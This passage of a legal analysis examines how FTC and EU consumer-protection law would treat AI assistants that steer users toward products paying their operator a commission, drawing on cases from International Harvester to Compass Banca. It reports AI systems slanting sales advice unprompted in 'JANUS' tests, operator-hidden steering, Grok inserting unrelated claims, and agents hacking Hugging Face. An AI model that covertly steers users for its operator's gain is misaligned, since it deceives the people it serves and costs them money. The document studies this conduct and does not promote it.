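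Personalization may also help the regulator. When a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. For an assistant's answer, the natural group is people who have just asked the same question. The class-picture advertisement did not answer a request for a comparison, but someone who asks an assistant which of two policies to buy will read everything in the reply as part of one, even if the assistant never says that one policy is better.

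### Why silence about the tractors was not deceptive

International Harvester sold gasoline tractors with the fuel tank in front of the driver. If the driver loosened the fuel cap while the engine was hot or running, fuel could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The FTC counted 12 such accidents with injuries among about 1.3 million tractors over more than 40 years. One person died and 11 suffered burns. The company had known of the danger for years before it gave farmers an adequate warning in 1980.

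An administrative judge found the company's silence deceptive, but the FTC reversed him on that point. It accepted that anyone who sells a tractor implies that it is reasonably fit for use, so silence about a serious defect would contradict that claim. But the accident rate was below 0.001%, and a tractor with a risk that small is still fit for use. The silence was therefore a pure omission, since it contradicted nothing the company had said or implied, and the FTC decided that pure omissions are not deceptive.

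It gave two reasons. First, buyers can have mistaken beliefs about anything, and the number of facts that might matter to someone is "literally infinite". Some shoppers might want to know about the sodium in canned beans, and others about the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A seller can't tell which fact matters to which shopper, so it would have to disclose them all, and the disclaimers would crowd out everything else in a television commercial. Second, a seller who says nothing about a subject usually hasn't made a deliberate choice, so the FTC can't presume that forcing disclosure would do more good than harm.

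Both reasons are weaker when the seller is an AI assistant. A user who asks for a comparison of two policies has told the assistant which facts matter, and the assistant has room to include them. Silence about the operator's commission may also be deliberate, like the silence about sponsorship in the book-buying experiment. The FTC could use these differences to argue for a narrower rule. But in 1984 it made no exception for deliberate silence, so an operator can reasonably rely on the decision as it stands.

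### The unfairness test and small losses

The FTC nevertheless found that International Harvester had broken the law, because its silence was unfair. The unfairness test, now in 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), requires an actual or likely injury that is substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It takes more work than the deception test because the FTC must weigh the injury against any benefits. The FTC skips that step in deception cases because it sees no benefit in deception.

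The tractor accidents were few but severe enough to count as substantial injury. Silence saved the company only the cost of a warning. Its eventual safety campaign, which included letters to 630,000 tractor operators, cost about $2.8 million. The FTC considered that modest compared with the injuries, and thought a clear sentence in the manual might have been enough and cost less.

The harder question was whether farmers could have avoided the accidents. They only had to leave the cap alone, which was common sense and was also in the manuals. But farmers routinely loosened caps, some several times a day to stop the hissing, because they didn't know that burning fuel could erupt. The FTC concluded that people can reasonably avoid an injury only if they understand both what to do and why it matters.

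A €14 loss is much less serious than a burn, but it can still count under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness. The agency ignores trivial and speculative harm, but an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". For example, if the steering changed the choices of 20,000 out of 100,000 buyers, they lost €280,000 in total. A regulator can add up small losses in this way, but it still has to show how many people the assistant influenced.

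The same 1980 statement also limits the argument that the assistant's warmth is unfair in itself because it wears down the user's judgment. The FTC recognizes undue influence, such as selling fake cures to cancer patients, but said it would act only against practices that are close to coercion and cause significant harm. An enthusiastic paragraph about travel insurance falls well short of that standard.

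### Applying the cases to the two insurance answers

Version one is a strong deception case, because its 30-day warning about B falsely implies that A doesn't have the same drawback. If the warning appears beside a description of A, the implied claim seems at least as clear as Kraft's calcium claim, and the FTC could probably rely on its own reading. If the warning comes several messages before the assistant describes A, the FTC would be wise to run a survey.

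The operator's best defence would be that the speed of payment is not material, because nobody chooses travel insurance on that basis. But the FTC treats performance as likely to be material, and how long a claim takes is part of how well insurance performs. An instruction to use the warning as a selling point would further weaken this defence.

Version two, the lopsided description, is much harder to prove deceptive. Some users might wrongly conclude that B covers less, but a short description, unlike the 30-day warning, could also mean that B is a plain product or that the assistant had less information about it. The FTC would probably need a survey comparing the lopsided answer with a fair one. If the lopsided answer led an additional 20% of readers to think that B covered less, ECM suggests that would be enough for deception. If it made people like A more without changing their beliefs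 about B, the deception case would fail.

That would leave unfairness, and each part of the test would be contested. The operator would say that users could avoid the loss by reading two policy documents. The tractor case supports the reply that users who don't know someone is paying for the advice have little reason to check it. But that reply works only if the payment is hidden, and these users also saw that A cost €14 more, a clearer hint than the farmers had.

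The weighing of benefits is just as uncertain. Adding "the cover is the same, and we earn a commission on A" costs almost nothing, but commissions may pay for a free assistant that people find useful. If the notice had as little effect as the labels in the book-buying experiment, the operator would lose few sales and buyers would save little money.

Even a successful unfairness case might not change much. International Harvester is about a missing fact, for which the usual remedy is disclosure. In that decision the FTC also thought that mandatory disclosure should mostly cover a product's fitness for use and its hidden safety hazards, and a commission is neither. The agency has gone further in its home insulation rule, which requires sellers to publish a standard measure of performance, on the ground that buyers otherwise had no way to compare products. A similar order could make the assistant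 mention that the cover is equal. But the assistant could mention this once and go on praising A, because nothing in International Harvester requires a seller to describe two products with equal enthusiasm.

Failing to disclose the commission is a pure omission only if the assistant says nothing related to it. That changes if a user asks whether the advice is independent and the assistant replies, truthfully, that it considers many insurers, or if the assistant gives an opinion such as "I'd go with A". The FTC generally doesn't challenge honest opinions, but it can act when a speaker doesn't hold the opinion or misrepresents its basis. It is unclear what it would mean for an assistant to hold an opinion honestly, but the second ground doesn't depend on that. An operator misrepresents the basis of a recommendation if it tells its assistant to favour A for the commission and lets users think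 the assistant chose A on its merits.

### The objection that all selling is selective

Sellers choose what to mention. A shop assistant praises the coat that pays the best commission, and nobody expects a car advertisement to list a rival's strengths. One objection to treating true but one-sided statements as deceptive is that most advertising would then be deceptive. Kraft made a version of this argument, warning that if companies could not predict which true facts would get them into trouble, they would replace useful comparisons with vague, feel-good commercials.

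The deception test requires the regulator to name a specific false belief and show that a significant minority of reasonable people would form it. It doesn't require balance. According to the FTC's *Generic copy test food health claims advertising*, a company may advertise a food's healthy side without disclosing its unhealthy side, unless the praise casts a "halo" over the whole product and leads a substantial number of people to assume there is no health risk. By the same standard, an assistant may praise policy A freely, but it may not lead users to believe that only policy B pays slowly.

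This reply protects ordinary salesmanship but gives up most of version two. A regulator that wanted to cover more of it would have to argue that people expect something different from an assistant than from a salesperson. That argument has some basis. Shoppers discount a salesperson's praise because they know who pays the salesperson, and they can't do the same if they think they are getting neutral help. The FTC has found deception where salespeople misrepresented why they had contacted a customer, and it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact because people are entitled to rely on them.

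But the agency would need evidence that users expect neutrality. It once dismissed a case against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its staff hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Sayyed similarly argues that users who accept an AI's answers without checking them are relying on the system, but that this doesn't show what they believe about its aims. The FTC's 2026 proposal to treat some hidden aims as deceptive in themselves also depends on whether users expect neutrality, and it raises free-speech problems.

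### How the current FTC treats AI companies

The law allows the FTC to do more than the present agency is willing to do, especially on unfairness. The clearest evidence is the case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts that the FTC announced the case in September 2024 as one of five involving AI. The complaint alleged that the tool gave subscribers the means to deceive people and was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled the case.

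Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented, objecting that the complaint alleged only potential injury, according to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability*, and that Rytr itself had made no misleading statement. Ferguson later became the agency's chair. On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to set aside the settlement order, with Rytr's consent. It concluded in its *Rytr Order* that the company had not violated the law and that the settlement burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. CFO Dive reported that the commissioners found no adequate allegation that the tool was likely to cause any injury, "much less substantial injury".

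Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair, although the statute also covers practices that are only likely to cause injury. A lawyer who proposed an unfairness case over version two would presumably have to show the commissioners that people had actually overpaid. It would be easier to persuade them to bring a case over version one, because a deception case doesn't require that evidence.

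Rytr is also a weaker precedent for operators than it may seem. Rytr supplied a tool, and the concern was how its customers might use it, whereas the operator in the insurance example talks to consumers itself and profits when they choose A. The developer that supplied the underlying model and had no part in the instructions is closer to Rytr's position. The FTC also said when it dropped the case that it would still pursue those who use AI to break the law.

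Ferguson has since been blunter about who is responsible. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he criticized companies for describing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) as if they were people. He argued that this language helps companies avoid liability for results they caused, and that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also opposed new AI laws for now and preferred to enforce existing ones.

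He was speaking after a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and he did not address sales advice. The principle easily covers an operator that tells its assistant to push policy A. It is less clear how it applies when the operator only sets a sales target and the model produces the slanted wording on its own, as models did in the *JANUS* tests. The difference shouldn't matter for a deception claim, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent.

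Ferguson also remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan expects it to become standard in practice for companies to keep detailed logs of who authorized an agent and what limits applied. But a remark at an event creates no duty to keep records. An operator that stores no conversations would find it harder to show that its assistant behaved well, although in a deception case the FTC has to prove what the assistant told its users.

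## The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden steering, and paid recommendations in chatbots

A deception case over the lopsided description of policy A looks weak because the description may leave users with no false belief about either policy. It may still mislead them about the assistant. Someone who asks which of two policies to buy probably assumes the assistant is trying to find the better one, when its operator has told it to sell A. On this view, the operator deceives users by hiding what it built the assistant to do, even if every sentence in the conversation is true.

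For decades, US law has barred sellers from hiding that they paid for a recommendation. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a much broader principle that would cover almost any hidden aim an AI company gives its system.

### Undisclosed payment

The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the agency applies the FTC Act to reviews, testimonials and other recommendations. The Guides call for clear and conspicuous disclosure when an endorser has a connection with the seller that affects how much weight people give the recommendation and that the audience would not expect. A typical case is a blogger who praises a product and earns a commission on each sale.

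The Guides define an endorsement as a message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser. This definition avoids the debatable question of whether an AI assistant has opinions at all. In the insurance example, the advertiser is the insurer that sells policy A, and the operator is in the blogger's position.

The FTC addressed disguised advertising separately in a 2015 policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements. The agency said an advertisement can mislead people about its source even if its claims about the product are all true. It had already acted against advertisements that looked like news articles and against salespeople who got through the door by hiding that they were selling something. Its staff also wrote to search engine companies in 2002 and 2013 about separating paid results from the rest.

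For a comparison chatbot, the closest precedent is probably the FTC's 2020 settlement with the operators of LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans and other financial products. The operators told visitors that payments did not affect the rankings, but according to the FTC they sold the best positions to the highest bidders. They paid $350,000. Because LendEDU had made an express promise, the case doesn't settle what happens when a site or an assistant says nothing about its independence.

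In International Harvester, the FTC decided that silence is not deceptive if it contradicts nothing the seller has said or implied. The disguised-advertising cases suggest that silence about a payment can fail this test, because an advertisement that looks like a news article implies that a journalist wrote it. If an assistant's answer similarly implies that its advice is impartial, then silence about the commission is a half-truth rather than a pure omission. Whether it implies this will depend on the setting. People who use a chatbot on an insurer's website presumably expect it to promote that insurer's policies, but people who ask a general assistant may not expect it to promote anything.

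In 2023, FTC staff attorney Atleson applied this guidance to chatbots in *The Luring Test*. He wrote that generative AI output, like search results, should distinguish clearly between organic and paid content. He also gave reasons why people might trust a chatbot more than a search page, including automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine because it seems neutral) and the use of personal pronouns and emojis, which can make a chatbot seem to be on the user's side.

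Atleson went further than the disclosure rules when he wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair if it causes people to act "contrary to their intended goals", and that the FTC was concerned about steering whether or not the company intended it. A user who wants the cheaper of two equal policies and buys the more expensive one fits that description. But his examples involved harmful decisions in areas such as finances, health and housing, and a staff post can't extend the law to cover every €14 loss.

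The disclosure rules are also weak because they require only disclosure. An operator that clearly states its commission can still favour A, and labels did little to reduce steering in the book-buying experiment.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and launched it in February. The advertisements appear in the free version and in Go, a low-cost subscription. Free users can opt out, but they then get fewer daily messages.

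"Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," OpenAI promised, adding that it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the organic answer. Chief executive Sam Altman similarly promised on X that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

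The business has grown quickly since. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and the ads were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. It gives the new total of countries as 83, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

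The advertisements have also become more closely tied to the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses a custom language model to infer what a user wants from several messages, then runs an auction and places a sponsored item. This does not in itself break the promise, because the conversation influences the advertisement, not the other way round. The promise would be in doubt if information about advertisers reached the model that writes the answers and changed what it wrote.

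If OpenAI secretly let ads influence its chatbot's answers, the FTC would not need a new theory, because "ads do not influence the answers" is an express claim that can be shown to be true or false. The agency presumes that express claims are material, and it would not need a survey to find out what this one means. This would be true even if every answer were accurate, because the false statement would be OpenAI's claim about the answers. The FTC has already brought several cases of this kind against AI companies. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) list cases about the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, a chatbot that could supposedly replace a lawyer, and AI weapons screening.

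The FTC would still have to prove that payment had influenced the answers. OpenAI's training records and instructions would be the best evidence. Comparing answers about the same company before and after it started advertising could also help, although the answers might have changed because the company launched a better product at the same time.

What the promise covers also depends on its exact wording. A commission on sales is not obviously an "ad", so an operator could argue that a promise about ads does not cover commissions. Altman's version is broader because it refers to money. Neither version covers a business that builds its own shopping assistant on an OpenAI model and has promised its customers nothing.

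In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as conversations that users can start with a business-sponsored agent after clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT. Someone who has just clicked an advertisement has good reason to expect a sales pitch, so it would be hard to argue that the agent hid its purpose. The ordinary rules on half-truths would still apply to what the agent says. A harder case would arise if users lost track of which agent they were talking to, since they might then assume that OpenAI's promise covered the sponsored agent.

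OpenAI could also withdraw its promise. But users who had relied on it for months might not notice a change to a help page, and the FTC does not accept fine print as a correction for a prominent claim. The more often a company had advertised its independence, the more clearly it would have to announce the change.

### The proposed statement, step by step

OpenAI's promise is unusually precise. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed to find a similar promise in the general marketing of AI. The agency announced the proposal on July 1 after a 2–0 vote and accepted comments until July 31. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

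The FTC's argument starts with its claim that AI companies have promised, in words or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. The agency bases this claim partly on advertising phrases such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", according to Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning. It also argues that the promise is implicit in the product, because people use AI systems to solve problems.

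The FTC reasons that people who hear this marketing expect a system to pursue the goal they give it, and generally to be accurate, unless someone tells them otherwise. Its main evidence is an AI developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without checking them.

A company is then likely to be deceiving its users if it deliberately steers the system towards some other goal without telling them. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the test as whether the company meant its system to give "a worse output in service of another objective". The company's reasons make no difference, whether it is acting on its own political views, responding to public pressure or complying with a state law.

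The FTC also treats the hidden goal as material without requiring evidence that it would affect anyone's decisions. Together, these steps satisfy the 1983 deception test.

The FTC excuses hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces because of the limits of the technology. It also excuses cybersecurity measures and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect. It accepts that AI systems usually serve several goals at once, often in ways that consumers expect.

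Finally, a company can avoid liability through disclosure. The notice must be clear and conspicuous and can't be buried in the terms of service. It must be more "persistent and prominent" the further the system departs from what people would expect. Steptoe, another law firm, points out that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough in practice.

The FTC's examples all concern ideology. One is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices". Another is Colorado's AI law, which the agency thinks could push companies to change outputs to avoid discriminatory results. The FTC also argues that the FTC Act overrides state laws that would require deception. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) reject this, arguing that only Congress can override state AI laws and that obeying them deceives nobody. Sayyed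 adds that a company could follow both the state law and the FTC Act by complying with the state law and telling users about it. The dispute has little bearing on sales advice, because no state requires an assistant to favour the policy that pays its operator.

### From ideology to commission

It's uncertain whether the FTC meant to include commercial steering. Its announcement of the proposal, FTC (2026), refers to companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives", and chairman Andrew Ferguson asked the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Inside Privacy (2026), the blog of the law firm Covington, describes the proposal's subject more broadly, as "undisclosed ideological or other objectives". PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, warned the advertising industry that the proposal affects any system designed to favour one output over another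 without telling users.

The reasoning applies to steering for commission at least as well as to ideological steering. Suppose an operator advertises its assistant as a way to find the right travel insurance. A user asks for the better of two policies, and the operator has secretly told the assistant to promote A. The operator has chosen a goal that the user didn't ask for and wouldn't expect. Anyone can also check that the output is worse for the user, since A gives the same cover for €14 more. In a dispute about history or politics, people may never agree on which output was worse.

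This theory could cover version two, which is hard to challenge under Kraft. The FTC would have to show that users expected an honest attempt to help and that the operator had hidden a different aim. It wouldn't have to show that the flat line about B made anyone think B covered less. One instruction could prove the hidden aim for every conversation, however different the answers were.

An accurate answer that leads someone to the wrong policy can still be worse under the FTC's test, though the operator could reply, among other things, that the proposal is about the suppression of *accuracy* and that its assistant said nothing inaccurate. The test refers to a worse output, not a false one, and accuracy is only one of the things users can expect.

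The operator might also say that it only gave the assistant a sales target and never told it to slant anything. Models in the *JANUS* tests slanted their wording without any such instruction. The proposal seems to cover this because it concerns the goals a company gives its system, and a sales target is one. It is less clear whether the proposal would cover an operator that rewarded longer conversations in training and accidentally produced a model that favoured expensive products. The operator could compare that to a hallucination, at least until it learned of the bias and kept using the model.

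The operator's best reply is probably that it did not make the claims the FTC quotes. Those come from marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and a travel company with a booking assistant has not adopted them. ACT, a trade association for developers, argues that expectations vary with a product's stated purpose, its audience, its use and what the company says about it. This argument would help a shop whose assistant is obviously there to sell, but it would do less for an operator that calls its assistant an independent adviser.

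An operator might also dispute materiality by citing the book-buying experiment, in which most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship. But those people had already chosen when they learned of it, and the FTC asks whether a fact is likely to affect the choice itself. Someone who learns before buying that the assistant earns a commission on A has a reason to compare prices.

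### Slogans and missing surveys

Sayyed accepts the proposal's aim and agrees that hidden goals can deceive people, but he objects to how the FTC tries to prove deception. The agency combined the marketing of several companies into a single promise by the whole industry, instead of looking for evidence of what each company's words implied.

He thinks much of that marketing is puffery. Nobody can test whether software is a "thinking partner". The companies' claims also differ. xAI has marketed its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic has said that it trains its model Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that this difference undermines the FTC's claim that consumers have no reason to expect different priorities from different systems.

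The FTC could correctly reply that it considers the overall impression of a message and that advertisers rarely state their central promise in words. But that is a reason to run a survey that shows people a chatbot's recommendation and asks whether they think anyone paid for it. The surveys in ECM BioFilms tested a single word in much the same way. Fentonmiller (2026), in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC did not identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed notes that the FTC's evidence that companies secretly distort facts consists of one news report about an employee's remarks.

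This gap may be easier to fill for commissions than for ideology. If people are asked whether they expected the seller to be paying for the advice, their answers are fairly easy to interpret. Asking what balance they expect between accuracy, safety, politeness and fairness is much harder, and the FTC concedes that consumers often expect a mixture.

Sayyed also points to a part of the 1983 statement that the FTC left out. It says the agency examines a practice closely before bringing a case if the product is cheap, bought often and easy to judge, because a seller who disappoints customers will lose them. He suggests that many AI services fit this description. That argument is weaker for hidden commissions. Users can easily judge whether an assistant writes a good letter, but they can't leave a seller over steering they don't notice, and most people in the book-buying experiment didn't notice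 it. Sayyed accepts that some outputs are harder to judge than others.

His other main complaint is that the FTC applies its principle selectively. A user who hits an undisclosed safety limit also doesn't get what they asked for, yet the FTC excuses some of these limits while criticizing changes made for equity. He proposes a neutral rule under which a hidden goal, whatever it is, is deceptive only if evidence shows that consumers expected something else and that the difference is material. This rule would drop the ideological focus and clearly cover commissions, provided the FTC had the evidence.

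### What "accurate" means

ZwillGen argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI models. A language model predicts likely text from patterns in its training data, and it becomes useful and reasonably accurate only after developers train it further and give it instructions. ZwillGen concludes that there is no neutral version for a developer to depart from. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the same point about the further training, which requires people to judge which answers are better.

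ZwillGen also doubts that most questions have a best answer. When it asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, ChatGPT named Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini named Henry Ford instead of Einstein. None of these lists is wrong. Even the exemption for hallucinations is hard to apply, because developers choose how often a model guesses instead of expressing uncertainty.

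These are good objections to a general standard of accuracy, but an investigator doesn't need one to show that a hidden commission influences advice. The investigator can leave the assistant unchanged and switch which insurer pays. If the recommendation follows the commission from one insurer to the other, the payment is influencing the advice, and nobody has to decide which policy is best. The book-buying experiment used the same logic when it assigned sponsorships at random.

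This test works best when the commission influences the model through an instruction that the investigator can edit. If an operator has trained the model to prefer A, there may be no copy without that training to compare it with. The investigator could still test products that differ only in who pays, but would need many more examples to separate the effect of payment from the effects of other qualities the model has learned to prefer.

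Instead of the proposal, ZwillGen recommends asking what a company has claimed about its system and whether it can support those claims. This test is established law and would work well against a false promise of independence, but it would do little about an operator that makes no claims and hides its commission.

### Misleading advertising or protected editing?

The First Amendment limits how far the US government can regulate speech, but it protects commercial speech, such as advertising, less than political or artistic speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, commercial speech is protected only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. An FTC case over a false promise of independence is therefore unlikely to raise a serious constitutional problem.

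Decisions about what a model should say are different. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that the government may not change the selection to make it more balanced. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, compares a platform's content guidelines to the rules OpenAI writes for ChatGPT, such as one to answer factual questions with information from reliable sources. Sayyed is more cautious. *Moody* did not decide whether the same protection covers AI training and outputs, and Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in her separate opinion.

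Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF ask readers to imagine the proposal applied to newspapers. A federal agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. Almost everyone would call that censorship. The groups also distrust the officials who would judge the truth. They point out that the Trump White House still disputes the result of the 2020 election, and warn that a future FTC could use the same power over answers on climate science or vaccines.

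The groups also expect uneven enforcement. They say the government has taken no action against xAI, although Grok has repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in response to unrelated questions and, after one update, praised Elon Musk unrealistically. President Trump has meanwhile attacked Anthropic as "radical left". A company might change its model to avoid an expensive investigation even if the FTC would lose in court.

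The FTC has no business correcting a newspaper's favorable review of a car. But if the carmaker paid for the review and the newspaper presents it as independent journalism, the FTC can treat it as a disguised advertisement. By the same reasoning, the FTC would leave an assistant's honest preferences alone but could act when the operator sells them. The groups themselves accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says that its product does one thing "while secretly designing it to do another".

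*Pittsburgh Press* (1973), which the ACLU cites for a different point, also suggests that arranging commercial information isn't always protected editing. A newspaper claimed editorial freedom to print job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The Supreme Court treated the arrangement as commercial speech and upheld a ban on it. But the case gives a regulator only partial support, because the hiring discrimination that the columns aided was itself illegal, whereas selling policy A is not.

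The First Amendment also limits what the FTC can order a company to say. Under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision, the government can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. "We earn a commission if you buy A" seems to qualify. It is much more doubtful that a statement that the company has put ideology before accuracy would qualify, because the company would have to accept the government's view of a disputed matter. Even a factual notice could fail if it is too burdensome, so an order to disclose the commission in every message might be harder to defend than an order to disclose it once beside the recommendation.

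Companies could also disclose the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives its assistant. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think a law requiring this may survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and a company would not have to describe its own motives. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. If a company steers its assistant by instruction, the published prompt would reveal the order to favour A. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice with the chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's persuasive effect. But a published prompt doesn't reveal what a company has trained into the model, and most shoppers would probably not look for the prompt.

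A rule requiring equal enthusiasm about A and B would be the hardest to defend. Regulators would have to judge the tone and emphasis of answers that mislead nobody, which comes close to balancing speech, a goal the Court rejected in *Moody*. The constitutional limit is therefore roughly the same as the limit of deception law. The FTC can probably act against a hidden commission or a false claim of independence, but not against one-sidedness alone.

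### No final statement by December

The comment period ended on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the FTC as processing the responses. Not all of them were hostile. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a policy institute, agreed in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue. By early December 2026, no final statement or enforcement case using the theory had come to light.

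A final policy statement would tell the public how the FTC intends to use its powers, but it would not change the law by itself. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's view. To bind the whole industry, the FTC would have to complete a long rulemaking with hearings and court review.

The FTC also doesn't need a final statement to bring a case over hidden commissions. It could rely on its existing guidance on endorsements and disguised advertising, and choose an operator that had called its advice independent. A case against an operator that had made no such claim would be riskier, because the FTC would have to persuade a court that people expect impartial advice from that kind of assistant. It has not yet published evidence that they do.

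## Compass Banca: framing and the average consumer under EU unfair-practices law

EU law gives regulators broader grounds than US law to act when an AI assistant omits information. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if the missing information contradicts something the seller has said or implied. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, formally *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a trader can break the law simply by leaving out information that a buyer needs. The Directive is less useful against an answer that leaves nothing out but is still lopsided. The leading judgment on such framing concerns an Italian bank that sold insurance alongside its loans.

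### The structure of the Directive

The Directive has five rules on unfairness, and breaking any one of them is enough.

| Rule | What makes a practice unfair | Must it be likely to change a consumer's decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklist (Annex I) | It matches a listed practice | No |
| Misleading actions (Article 6) | It contains false information, or its presentation deceives | Yes |
| Misleading omissions (Article 7) | It leaves out or obscures material information, or hides its commercial intent | Yes |
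| Aggressive practices (Articles 8 and 9) | Harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs free choice | Yes |
| General clause (Article 5) | It falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts behaviour | Yes |

Outside the blacklist, the benchmark is the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, the benchmark becomes the average member of that group. Any transactional decision can be at stake, including whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep a product.

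Article 6 is the obvious rule for steering with true statements, since it covers correct facts presented in a misleading way. The deception has to concern something on the Article's list, such as the price or the product's main characteristics. The list also includes the motives for the commercial practice, so the Article can apply when a seller misleads people about why it is recommending a product.

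Article 7 applies when a trader omits material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision. It also applies when a trader fails to identify its commercial intent, unless the context makes that intent apparent.

The general clause is for practices that the other rules don't cover. Professional diligence means the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from a trader, in line with honest market practice and good faith in its field. But Article 5 allows ordinary advertising exaggeration, so enthusiasm alone does not breach it.

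### A loan and an insurance policy

From January 2015 to July 2018, Compass Banca offered people taking out personal loans insurance against events such as illness. Customers could take the loan without the insurance, but the bank presented the two together and had customers sign both contracts at the same time.

The Italian Competition Authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, argued that this framing led customers to buy insurance they thought was compulsory. Framing means presenting a choice in a way that changes what people prefer. The policy covered misfortunes that could stop someone repaying the loan, so the two products looked like one package. According to *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025), the authority also stressed that loan applicants typically need money quickly.

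The authority asked for a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The bank refused, partly because its competitors would not have to do the same. Instead, it offered to let customers cancel the insurance without affecting the loan. It also offered to contact them after seven days to ask whether they still wanted the policy, and to pay the premium for that week. The authority rejected the offer, found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

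The bank said it had told customers that the insurance was optional and had given them the relevant documents. On appeal, the Italian Council of State asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the average consumer should still be modelled on the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory. The Council pointed to research on bounded rationality, which finds that people often decide with limited information and attention and change their preferences when the same offer is presented differently.

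### What the Court held

In *Compass Banca SpA v Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024), the Court kept the established definition of the average consumer but read it generously. "Well-informed" covers what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not details of the particular deal, which are the trader's job to supply. An operator therefore can't argue that the average buyer already knew that claims on policy A also take up to 30 days.

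The Court also accepted that a reasonably observant person can have cognitive biases, but a risk of bias is not enough. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice would affect such a person's consent so much that it materially distorts their behaviour. The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) calls this a high bar, and Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to disagree about when a case meets it.

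The Court was less receptive to the authority's claim that the practice was aggressive. Framing is not on the blacklist, and the Court didn't think it amounted to harassment or coercion in the everyday sense of those words. Undue influence requires pressure, and offering two products together without a pause does not in itself involve any, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. The practice could still be misleading if it made customers believe they couldn't get the loan without the insurance. The Court left that question to the Italian judges.

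The Court's adviser had been more receptive to the authority's argument, writing in the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* that a trader can exercise undue influence through the way it presents an offer. The judgment doesn't rule this out, since the Court said only that this kind of framing is not aggressive by itself. An authority can presumably still treat framing as one element of an aggressive practice if it can also point to pressure. In July 2025 the Italian Council of State likewise held that framing is not aggressive by itself, according to a digest from Giustizia Amministrativa, the website of Italy's administrative courts.

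Once an authority has found a practice unfair, the Court allows it to order a pause between signatures, unless something less restrictive would work equally well. An authority can't impose such a pause on everyone in advance unless national legislation clearly provides for it. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be an order to show price, cover and commission side by side before a purchase. An order to stop recommending policies altogether would be much harder to justify.

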